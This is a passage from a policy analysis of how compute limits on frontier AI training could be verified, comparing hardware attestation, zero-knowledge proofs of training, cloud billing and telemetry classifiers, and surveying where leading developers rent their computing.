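Each report covers only one protected area, so a second, unmonitored virtual machine could run on the same hardware. Gloria Z considers this the plan's main weakness. If a data center with 10,000 GPUs hid 1 percent of its computing, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days.

Violations would be easier to detect if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose A rented 200,000 H100s for 90 days. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate that Gloria Z assumes, A would have to hide about 6 percent of its chip-hours to carry out one forbidden run. The real share would be more than twice as large, because chips in training run well below their peak speed. Comparing B's invoice with A's reports could expose a gap of that size.

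Baker and colleagues suggest closing the gap through secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software issued a certificate for every workload, A couldn't omit one without tampering with the chip. Secure boot would have to be permanently enabled on every chip A uses.

### The same protection keeps the provider out

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers that attestation can prove "to any party" that a rented machine is running only trusted software. It also says that its own operators cannot get into that machine, and that no person or system can log in to the underlying servers or read a customer's memory there.

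Confidential computing therefore lets A prove something to C while making B a less informed witness. B still bills A and can measure power and network traffic from outside, but it can't look inside a workload to settle a doubt. A might welcome that privacy even without an agreement, since B also builds models and could learn from A's methods.

A decides who receives the reports. If A turns on the protection for ordinary security reasons and keeps the reports to itself, B knows less than before and C learns nothing new. An agreement would have to require A to send the reports to C's auditor, and a missing report would have to count as a possible violation.

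Large companies already rely on this protection when they use each other's data centers. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Apple would run part of its Private Cloud Compute service, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, on Google's infrastructure. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), the service combines protections from Intel and Nvidia with Google's Titan security chip and an open-source software layer that Apple and Google built together. This is encouraging for hardware attestation between competitors, but the service runs finished models, whereas a frontier training run would have to keep the same protection working across tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

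### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A could use one to prove that a training run followed a declared procedure and stayed below an agreed size, while keeping its data and model design secret. C would check the mathematics without having to trust a signing key inside the training chips.

Until recently, the computing overhead looked prohibitive. Baker and colleagues estimated it at about 500,000 times the computation of training itself. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a blueprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, that they expect would add only 2 to 10 percent to the computation for training.

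Before training starts, A publishes a hash that commits it to its dataset, its initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, A's machines publish hashes of intermediate results from every layer of the model at every step. Separate devices hash the data passing between servers, so that A can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

The auditor then picks a step and a random sample of the numbers calculated in it. A repeats that step and proves that the sampled numbers follow from the declared procedure and match the published hashes. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the numbers is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

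If the promise was about a run's size, A would also commit to a maximum number of operations. Each step would add to a running total, and A could no longer produce a valid proof once the total passed the maximum. This would give C much better evidence about that run than B's invoice would. But the proof covers only runs that A has registered, so C would still need the inventory and record of use that Lifland calls for.

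Most of the blueprint's savings come from proving only a sample of the results. The GPUs do their normal work, whereas earlier systems translated the whole calculation into a form of arithmetic that suits proofs but differs from what GPUs do.

The remaining overhead for A comes mainly from making the GPUs' results repeatable. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so two runs of the same step can differ slightly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of preventing this at 1.6 to 8.2 percent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s. They apply that range to a 405-billion-parameter model but have not measured the total overhead at that scale. They also acknowledge that some common ways of dividing a large model among chips would add more overhead until someone writes new software for them.

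They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or by mid-2029 if work began at publication. They estimate six to ten years for custom verification chips. Even the proof of concept would arrive after January 2027, when Dean and Larsen want a cap on capabilities research to start.

The blueprint lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model, even one with only a million parameters, in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and failure to produce one would force a redesign.

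The basic design also doesn't yet cover everything frontier developers do today. It covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every piece of text, but not reinforcement learning, runs spread across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important to frontier capability. Hardware faults are another problem, because a run on the scale of the 405-billion-parameter model would suffer roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and an individual error looks the same as deliberate tampering.

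The design also depends on equipment in the data center. In the stronger version, the auditor installs its own device to monitor traffic between servers. In the weaker version, a network card signs its own reports, which again requires trusting a manufacturer. When A rents its chips from B, B would have to let the auditor install and inspect the device, so B would still help produce the evidence.

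### How ready the technology is

Three reviews rate hardware evidence as plausible but unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of trusted execution environments as "medium" and estimates that governments could put them to use in one to four years. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. The paper gives the same rating, with an estimate of one to six years, to a data center that both sides trust enough to rerun parts of each side's training. Both estimates assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and no such effort has followed. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates.

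Baker and colleagues conclude that features built into AI chips offer the clearest view of what those chips do, but face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". They cite Intel's count, which found that researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues still think existing features may be secure enough.

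Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Ansari lists cloud billing records as "currently deployable", and workload attestation and cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without a working prototype. One of Ansari's reasons for rating attestation low may be out of date. Ansari says confidential computing on GPUs doesn't support work across several GPUs, but cites a source from 2024, when Nvidia had already suggested it would add such support.

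These ratings may be too pessimistic for an agreement between companies. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, ask whether the technology could withstand a government determined to cheat. Ansari distinguishes companies from governments and argues that even a treaty needs only hardware that reveals tampering, not unbreakable hardware. A company that tampered with chips would need several employees to keep the secret and would risk its contracts and reputation. Those risks may deter A, although the gain from cheating could also be very large.

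### Who makes the chip, holds the keys and runs the building

Hardware attestation reduces C's dependence on what A and B say, but C still has to trust whoever controls the hardware. Gloria Z considers the manufacturer's keys the hardest part to accept. Anyone who can use or certify those keys could sign a report about software that never ran, even without having the chip. The manufacturer also normally decides which system software the chip will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier by changing the keys.

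Physical access matters because manufacturers designed these protections mainly against software attacks. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a government with access to the machines to extract keys by intercepting signals between a processor and its memory. A has that access if it owns the data center, but if it rents from B, the machines are in B's building and A would need B's help. Attestation is therefore strongest when B has no reason to help A cheat, which is also when B's own statement would be most believable.

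When a developer rents Nvidia chips in a data center, Nvidia holds the keys that sign the chips' reports and the cloud provider runs the building. Nvidia can forge a report and the cloud provider can attack the machine, but neither the provider nor the developer controls the keys. This separation disappears when the cloud provider designs the chip, as Google does with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon does with Trainium.

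Google has built attestation into its TPUs for its own use. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the sixth generation, Trillium, was the first to have a hardened platform with protection comparable to that of a typical trusted execution environment. Google uses the platform to run its Gemini models on users' private data. Only attested workloads can run there, and administrators can't access them. Google's Titan chip anchors the attestation, and Google's own systems compare the result with internal reference values and issue the keys.

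Outsiders have examined part of this system. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days on a review that included the hardened TPU platform. Google also publishes hashes of the software it uses and plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. These steps make it riskier for Google to change the system secretly, but Google still controls the evidence.

Customers who rent TPUs don't appear to have an equivalent. When Lugani and Narjala announced new confidential computing products in June 2026, they named processors from Intel and AMD and GPUs from Nvidia, but no TPUs. The technologies Google Cloud lists for its attestation service also come from Intel and AMD. Google now lets some customers have Intel check reports independently, which would help C if A rented supported hardware, but a developer training on TPUs probably can't yet give C such a report.

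Amazon offers customers more evidence, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the Trainium chip. In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its rented machines, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs". The evidence comes through NitroTPM, part of Amazon's own security system. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS said that the second generation of Trainium would support an end-to-end encrypted path for AI data. That would protect A's data from Amazon, but it wouldn't necessarily let the chip sign its own report.

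Amazon has also strengthened the software that separates customers from one another. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the use of formal verification, a mathematical method for proving that software behaves as specified. The proof helps C only if Amazon is running that software, and Amazon's own hardware provides the evidence that it is.

A report from Amazon's hardware about a customer's work is thus close to a machine-signed attestation from Amazon itself. It is still harder to falsify than a letter signed by one manager, because someone would have to misuse closely guarded keys or install altered software, perhaps on thousands of machines.

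C could spread its trust more widely by relying on devices outside the chip. Baker and colleagues propose network taps and power sensors that both sides inspect before installation, and whose designers could put security ahead of speed. But these devices measure a chip's activity only indirectly, so they leave a larger margin of error, and precise coverage could require one for every chip. Gloria Z points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which outsiders can examine, although it is hard to confirm that a factory built a chip to the published design.

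The differences between chips matter because a developer can use several kinds. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025) lists Project Rainier, built for Anthropic, among Amazon's recent infrastructure projects, and Anthropic also rents from Google and Microsoft. If reports from Nvidia chips were reliable and reports from TPUs weren't available, a developer that wanted to cheat would put the forbidden run on TPUs. C would then have to rely instead on Google's records or an auditor for those chips.

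## What billing and telemetry records show about a workload

If C can't get signed reports from A's chips, it has to rely on B's ordinary records, which nobody designed as evidence for a competitor. Some of these records are hard for A to falsify but show little about its work, while others show much more but pass through software that A controls.

### Six layers of knowledge

B's knowledge of A comes in six layers:

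- The contract and bills show what A ordered, for how long and at what price. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill by the second or hour for machines on demand and by the day or month for reserved ones. They also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. This layer includes correspondence too. A developer that wants 50,000 chips has to discuss networking, cooling and deadlines with B's staff, who may learn what the cluster is for.
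- Allocation records show which chips A holds, which building they are in and how the machines connect to each other. Two machines without a fast connection are unlikely to be working on the same large job.
- Network switches can log the time, size, source and destination of each transfer between machines without recording its contents.
- Sensors measure how much power the machines draw and how hot they get.
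- Counters on each chip record details such as how busy it is, how much memory is in use and how fast its clock is running.
- The customer's content consists of its code, data and model weights. According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't look at it without permission unless they need to keep the cluster running or the law compels them.

How many of these layers B can use depends on how A rents. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a customer with whole machines to itself usually works inside a virtual machine or container, which the provider's operators can't see into. Other customers rent the bare machine and install everything themselves. Either way, A normally controls the driver, the software through which programs use the chip and read its counters, so B gets either no counter readings or readings from software that A could alter.

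B can still measure a workload from the outside under confidential computing, because a switch needs the destination address of an encrypted transfer to route it, and a chip doing encrypted work still draws power.

| Layer | A rents whole machines and controls the driver | A also uses confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and billing | Available | Available |
| Chip allocation and location | Available | Available |
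| Network traffic | Available if B runs the switches | Same, but contents stay encrypted |
| Power and temperature | Available from B's own sensors | Available from B's own sensors |
| On-chip counters | B depends on A's software | B depends on A's software or signed reports |
| Customer content | Off limits under the contract | Out of B's reach |

Signals from outside the customer's software can reveal a good deal about a workload. Chen and colleagues built a monitoring system, Unveil, that uses only measurements available to the machine's operator. In one test, they fine-tuned a small language model on two GPUs and deliberately placed some of the communication work on the wrong side of the computer, which made the job take 10.5 percent longer. Unveil distinguished the slow runs from the normal ones and identified the fault.

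An unusual pattern can be hard to explain, even for a provider that wants to help its customer. Chen and colleagues cite a report from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba about a deployment of 100,000 GPUs, where engineers had to diagnose 80 serious slowdowns by hand over 18 months, and a single slowdown could occupy a team for a month.

### From chip-hours to operations

Billing gives C the firmest number, but it is in chip-hours. The conversion to operations is:

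operations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization here means the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent utilization, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. Chen and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours, about 4 percent as many, for training its V3 model on H800s, a related Nvidia chip.

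B's invoice shows the 70 million but not the 40 percent utilization. If B can establish only that utilization was between 30 and 50 percent, the same bill is consistent with anywhere from 0.75 × 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. If the limit is 10²⁶, A could be anywhere from 25 percent below it to 25 percent above it, and B couldn't tell C whether A had exceeded it.

The number of chip-hours also depends on the assumed peak speed. Heim and colleagues estimate 130 million chip-hours at 34 percent utilization. At the same utilization and Nvidia's rated speed, the run would need only 83 million, so their estimate implies a peak speed of roughly 630 trillion operations per second.

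The difference changes how much slack a limit leaves. A customer with 200,000 H100s for 90 days has enough computing for six forbidden runs if each needs 70 million chip-hours, but only three if each needs 130 million. An audit that missed 6 percent of that computing would miss more than a third of a run in the first case and a fifth in the second. A and C would have to specify the conversion for each type of chip in their agreement before they could use B's invoices to check compliance.

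If B only needs to rule a run out, it can avoid these assumptions by supposing that every chip worked at its full rated speed the whole time, which no real job achieves. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 28 million chip-hours, or 14 million if A used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's rated speed. The customer with 5,000 H100s used 11 million chip-hours, which is too few in either case, but B needs a better estimate for a frontier developer.

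Heim and colleagues use the term "theoretical" for an estimate based on rented hardware and assumed utilization. An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as a chip's operation count, memory traffic or power draw. If measurements narrowed A's utilization to between 38 and 42 percent, the same bill would correspond to 0.95 to 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations.

Good measurements of this kind are hard to get from outside. Nvidia's standard utilization counter shows how much of the time the chip was busy, but B needs to know what percentage of its peak speed the chip reached. Other counters come closer, but B can read them only through A's driver. Power readings are harder to falsify, but Heim and colleagues note that power doesn't rise in proportion to performance, so B would have to calibrate its readings for each type of machine. Even a perfect measurement would include operations unrelated to the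 run.

### Which chips worked together

A limit on run size applies to each run separately, so B also needs to know how A divided its chips among jobs. Network traffic can show this. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built to find slowdowns in large training jobs. The provider they studied could see which machines each customer rented, but not how many jobs the customer ran or which machines each job used.

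LLMPrism relies on the fact that a chip in a training job communicates only with other chips in the same job. It starts with every chip in its own group and merges two groups whenever a switch records traffic between them. Switches can't record traffic that stays inside a single machine, so the system also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it picked out 19 training jobs from one minute of records. The researchers checked the result with the customers.

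LLMPrism also infers how a developer split training across chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different data, then exchange large amounts of information at the end of each training step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes small, equal-sized results to the next group. In five jobs that each used 1,024 GPUs, LLMPrism correctly identified the kind of communication between every pair of chips. In another job of that size, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3 percent.

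With records like these, B could settle some cases without learning what A's jobs were for. Suppose A rents 50,000 H100s for 58 days, and the traffic shows 50 separate groups of 1,000 chips. Each group has about 1.4 million chip-hours, a twentieth of the minimum for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. No group could have completed such a run alone, so B would only have to check that the groups weren't combining their results by some slower route.

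A might object to this analysis even though B never opens a file. Jiang and colleagues explain that customers hide a job's machine count and parallelism from providers for privacy reasons, and LLMPrism recovers both.

Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism only on training jobs, most or all of them from internal customers. A large model serving the public can also run on several machines that constantly exchange data, and the study didn't examine whether LLMPrism could tell such a service from training. LLMPrism therefore lets B measure a job's size but not yet identify its type.

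### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out from other workloads because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet. Their evidence in 2024 came from much smaller systems. Classifiers trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from an MIT computing cluster had distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if mistakes led providers to report innocent customers to a regulator.

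Two experiments in 2026 tested more directly whether an observer can tell that a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, start from a difference between training and inference. Inference needs only a forward pass through the model, while training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

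Rahman and Tajdari read nine GPU counters once a second, covering how busy the chip and its memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving to and from the rest of the computer. Reading them doesn't slow the job or expose its code or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

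Their classifier used patterns over time within 30-second windows, such as regular rises and falls in power. A simpler test would measure how many operations a job performs for each byte it moves through memory, but 101 of the 286 non-training configurations the researchers tried fell within the range typical of training.

The classifier correctly identified whether a window showed training 98.2 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. When the researchers trained it on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the other, its accuracy was above 99 percent whichever model they left out.

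A false-positive rate of 3 percent still mislabels a lot of computing at the scale of a frontier developer. Suppose A used 432 million chip-hours entirely to serve customers. B's classifier would label about 13 million of them as training, which is nearly a fifth of what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. If instead a tenth of A's chip-hours were training, more than a fifth of the hours labeled as training would have been used for something else.

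B could reduce these errors by combining readings from thousands of chips over several days, since a large run should look like training on nearly all of its chips at once. This works well if the errors are random, but it won't help if a particular kind of inference resembles training, because the resemblance will appear on every chip that runs it.

The classifier also needs a confidence threshold for reporting training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold, which would catch every run but raise more false alarms, and a cloud provider to prefer a high one, to avoid accusing legitimate customers. C's preference would be closer to the regulator's, so the agreement would need to set the threshold instead of leaving it to B.

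The result also depends on Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that nobody can tamper with the counter readings, but a customer that controls the driver might be able to. They call for a protected way to read the counters, signed readings and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. B would therefore need some of the same hardware protections that C would need to avoid relying on B's statements.

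The other experiment measured electrical current instead of using the counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on language models that weren't in its training data.

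The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip is less active than during the rest of the calculation. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so B might not need such a fast recorder.

As the cloud provider, B already has physical access to the machines, so it could install outside probes without touching A's software. The probes would keep working even if A used confidential computing. C would still have to trust B to handle the recordings honestly or send an inspector to check the equipment. A might also resist, because it would not want a competitor to have recordings that could reveal its models' design and weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered both from physical signals.

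In both experiments, disguising training runs made them harder to detect. Detection rates fell below half in the worst cases, but training the classifiers on similar examples reversed most of the decline.

### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier cluster. The largest machines that Rahman and Tajdari used had eight GPUs, and a 50,000-chip cluster would need 6,250 of them. Their largest training jobs used models with 70 billion parameters, while Gargiulo and Kulp used models with at most 21 billion.

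Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive on larger clusters because the machines have to communicate so much. The regular patterns that Jiang and colleagues found in 1,024-GPU jobs support this. But Rahman and Tajdari say their tests didn't include inference for many users at once. This is a serious gap, because frontier developers use their chips much of the time to serve customers, and B would have to distinguish that work from training.

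A large training run would be visible on an electricity meter. According to Ansari, training the open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Running 50,000 H100 chips, each rated at a maximum of 700 watts, would use up to 840,000 kilowatt-hours a day. But Ansari notes that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling, and found no published false-positive rates for detecting training this way.

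The experiments also used only Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari leave Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and chips from AMD and Huawei to future work. As chip designers, Google and Amazon may have access to measurements that outsiders lack. They could also build a classifier for frontier training from records of their own training runs. But C would have trouble checking such a classifier unless the provider let outsiders test it.

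Telemetry is weakest at distinguishing one kind of training from another. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, should look fairly uniform. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces answers, which is inference, and then training adjusts its weights according to how good the answers were. These steps can run on different chips. If a developer used 80 percent of the chips in a reinforcement learning run to produce answers, a classifier that judged every chip correctly would label only 20 percent of the chips as training.

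The experiments don't show how B should handle this. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training, distributed training and fine-tuning among their ordinary training jobs but have no category for reinforcement learning. If the agreement counts all the computing that goes into a model, B would have to link the chips producing answers to the chips updating the weights. Traffic between the two groups might help, but B would have to infer its purpose.

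Safety work is harder to identify because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests using the same operations and chips it uses to make the model better at programming. Power readings and counters can't show the purpose of the training, so telemetry isn't enough to enforce a cap on capabilities research like the one Dean and Larsen propose, though it could help their auditor. Heim and colleagues note that a machine draws considerably more power when working than when idle, so B's meters could expose a secret job on chips that A had reported as idle.

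Heim and colleagues propose that a provider combine classification with questions to the customer. The provider would list which types of cluster it rents could train a frontier model efficiently. It would run or simulate known workloads on them, record the telemetry and use it to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then check customers' declarations against telemetry from their workloads and follow up when the classification was uncertain.

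Checking A's account against B's records is more realistic than expecting B to identify every job from its power draw. B would then tell C only that the account was consistent with the records, and that statement would be weaker if the records also fit many other accounts.

### A provider that acted on its business records

Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit show how a cloud company can investigate a customer without reading its files, and how much it can miss. The case has nothing to do with AI training, but it involved a large customer that Microsoft suspected of breaking its rules.

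Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm in May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about Israel's use of its technology in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

On August 6, The Guardian reported allegations that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants.

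On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit within the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and hadn't opened the customer's content. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

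B could investigate A much as Microsoft investigated its customer. Its invoices and correspondence might show that A had ordered a large cluster and discussed a training deadline, and B could act on that evidence without seeing any code. But Microsoft had help from The Guardian's reporting, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. C might not have such a source inside A.

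The May review is more worrying for C than the rest of the case. Microsoft's statement that it had found no evidence of a violation, made with an outside firm's help, resembles what C would want from B. Four months later, Microsoft disabled services to the same customer. The company may have been honest in May but not known which records to examine until The Guardian published specific allegations.

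Microsoft had also said in May that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud operations, which other companies supported. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that Covington's factual findings hadn't changed. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was permitted. According to press reports that Microsoft cited, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider.

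## How much frontier training any one provider can see

The Israeli ministry would have put its data outside Microsoft's records by moving it to a competing cloud. AI developers don't have to move to limit what any one provider can see. Those that rent already use several providers at once, and those that own their data centers may hardly use an outside provider at all.

### Where the leading developers train

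No public register lists where companies train their models, but researchers can estimate how many chips each large site holds. Epoch AI does this for 99 AI data centers, using satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100s.

The table below uses these site estimates and Epoch AI's median estimates of the total computing each developer used at the end of 2025, including inference. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI doesn't date its site figures, but they probably come from the second half of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the directory covered only a little over 60 sites in July. The figure for Google's Columbus sites comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as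 reported in *Data Centers 2026*.

| Developer | All computing used, December 2025 | Sites it or its parent owns | Dedicated clusters run by others | Other rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Very little | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon): 818,000, second half of 2026; Colossus 1, Memphis (SpaceX): about 280,000, May 2026; Anthropic Direct: size unpublished | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, part of Colossus 2: split unpublished |
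| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Very little | Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle): 1,019,000, second half of 2026 | Microsoft, CoreWeave: split unpublished |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own sites, including Columbus, Ohio: about 500 megawatts for AI, 2026 | None known | Google rents about 280,000 from SpaceX, from October 2026 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Prometheus, Ohio: 770,000, second half of 2026 | None known | About 91,000, December 2025 |
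| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | Colossus 2, Memphis: 1,475,000, partly rented out, second half of 2026 | None known | About 61,000, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | No estimate | Fairwater Atlanta: 769,000, shared with OpenAI, second half of 2026 | None known | CoreWeave: amount unpublished |

The site figures don't add up to the totals because developers and their providers installed many chips during 2026. New Carlisle alone grew from about 470,000 H100-equivalents to 818,000. The table also leaves out much of the world's AI computing capacity, since Liang reports that the sites in the July directory held about 27 percent of what was deployed.

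At the end of 2025, Amazon could have vouched for about half of Anthropic's computing. It ran New Carlisle, which Anthropic used, and a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which Anthropic probably used too. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. By the third quarter, short-term contracts made up $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported almost the same amount from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX's share of the chips was probably smaller than its share of the bill, since Anthropic pays much more for short-term computing. Even so, SpaceX, a rival that supplied Anthropic with nothing in 2025, became one of its main suppliers within months.

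A provider's share of training can also change without a new contract. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's software for deciding which work to run on which chips across its cloud providers. If Anthropic moved a training run from Amazon's chips to Google's and moved the work of serving customers the other way, both companies' invoices could stay the same.

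Some planned sites would concentrate training with one provider. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a site under construction, where Oracle owns the chips, will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. That is nearly three times what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Oracle would then see a lot of OpenAI's work.

OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use while their largest projects are under construction, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). If 25 megawatts reached the computers, a site could run about 12,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which do the work of about 30,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. A witness that watched only the giant campuses, as Egan and Heim's argument might suggest, would miss such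 a run.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's filings for its share sale give the most detailed public account of how a frontier developer spreads its computing across providers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Press reports put Anthropic's total commitments at between about $540 billion and $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the filing contains several overlapping measures that can't simply be added up.

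In later amendments, Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion in early November and $900.9 billion on November 10. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts $70.7 billion of the latest total in the 12 months after September 2026 and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Most of the money is for computing and supporting infrastructure.

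The amendment from early November also set out the minimum payments to each hyperscaler. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google will receive at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if Anthropic leaves the capacity idle. Together these minimums are about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion.

Much of the rest is with companies that earlier plans for cloud oversight barely covered. Forlini reports agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also lists contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, that appear to be worth about $85 billion. Anthropic is also leasing chips directly, with Broadcom as its largest partner.

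These sums show where Anthropic expects to get its computing, but they don't reliably show where it trains today. They cover payments over almost twenty years and include buildings and power. Some payments may never fall due. Cape Fear Advisors report that $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or is open to termination. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027, so if C relied on SpaceX as a witness to Anthropic's training, it could then lose that witness.

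Even less is public about where the computing is located. Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts of computing by October 2026, but Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites. C therefore can't use public sources to list every provider whose statement it needs. A would have to supply the list, and an auditor would have to check it.

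### What the operator of each kind of site knows

How much an operator can report depends on what it controls. SpaceX owns both the building and the chips at Colossus 2, so the developer is also the operator. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site still had only its initial 110,000 chips in January 2026, and SpaceX reports its capacity to investors. This evidence could help an auditor check an inventory of SpaceX's chips, but it doesn't show what SpaceXAI ran on them. SpaceX acts as a provider only for the part of the site it rents out, where its customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor.

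A developer that leases a building divides knowledge of its training among several companies. Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that partners operate for it, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such facility opened in 2026 and that Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. At other planned US sites, the investors Macquarie and GIC will own the buildings and Anthropic will pay rent, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

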